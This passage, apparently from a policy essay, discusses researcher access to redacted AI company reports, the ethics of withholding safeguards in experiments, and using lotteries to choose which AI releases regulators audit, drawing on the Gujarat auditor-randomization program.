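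These records are useful only if researchers can read them. After assessing how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, METR disclosed that the company had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative (METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026)). Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping competitors, which is a legitimate concern. A law could let vetted researchers study confidential reports on government premises, with officials checking what they publish. But when only five companies file reports, readers could identify them even with the names removed, so some findings would have to stay inside government.

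### Is it wrong to withhold a safeguard?

The main ethical objection to these experiments is that if a safeguard might prevent a catastrophe, leaving some models without it endangers people for the sake of a study. Unlike patients in a medical trial, who agree to take part, the people a dangerous model could harm would have no choice. This objection is decisive when there is good reason to think the safeguard works, as with a filter that blocks help with biological weapons.

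The objection to using a lottery is weaker for audits, because there are too few auditors to examine everything. If a regulator can audit only 10 of 40 releases, 30 will go unaudited whether it picks the 10 by lottery or by some other method.

The regulator could instead audit the 10 riskiest releases. If those audits would find 8 serious flaws and 10 random audits would find 4, the lottery would leave 4 more flaws undiscovered. A compromise is to audit the 5 riskiest releases without a lottery, then draw lots for the other 5 places among 10 releases that seem about equally risky. That still allows 252 possible draws, and it reduces safety little if the regulator can't tell which of the 10 are riskier. The result would apply only to medium-risk releases. The regulator should also decide in advance what finding would end the experiment early.

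Many of the most useful lotteries don't withhold anything from participants. Every plant in the Gujarat experiment had to submit an audit, and the lottery decided only which auditing system each plant came under. After the results came in, the state made the random assignment of auditors permanent. According to J-PAL, software has matched auditors with factories across Gujarat since 2015, so neither auditors nor officials can choose who inspects whom.
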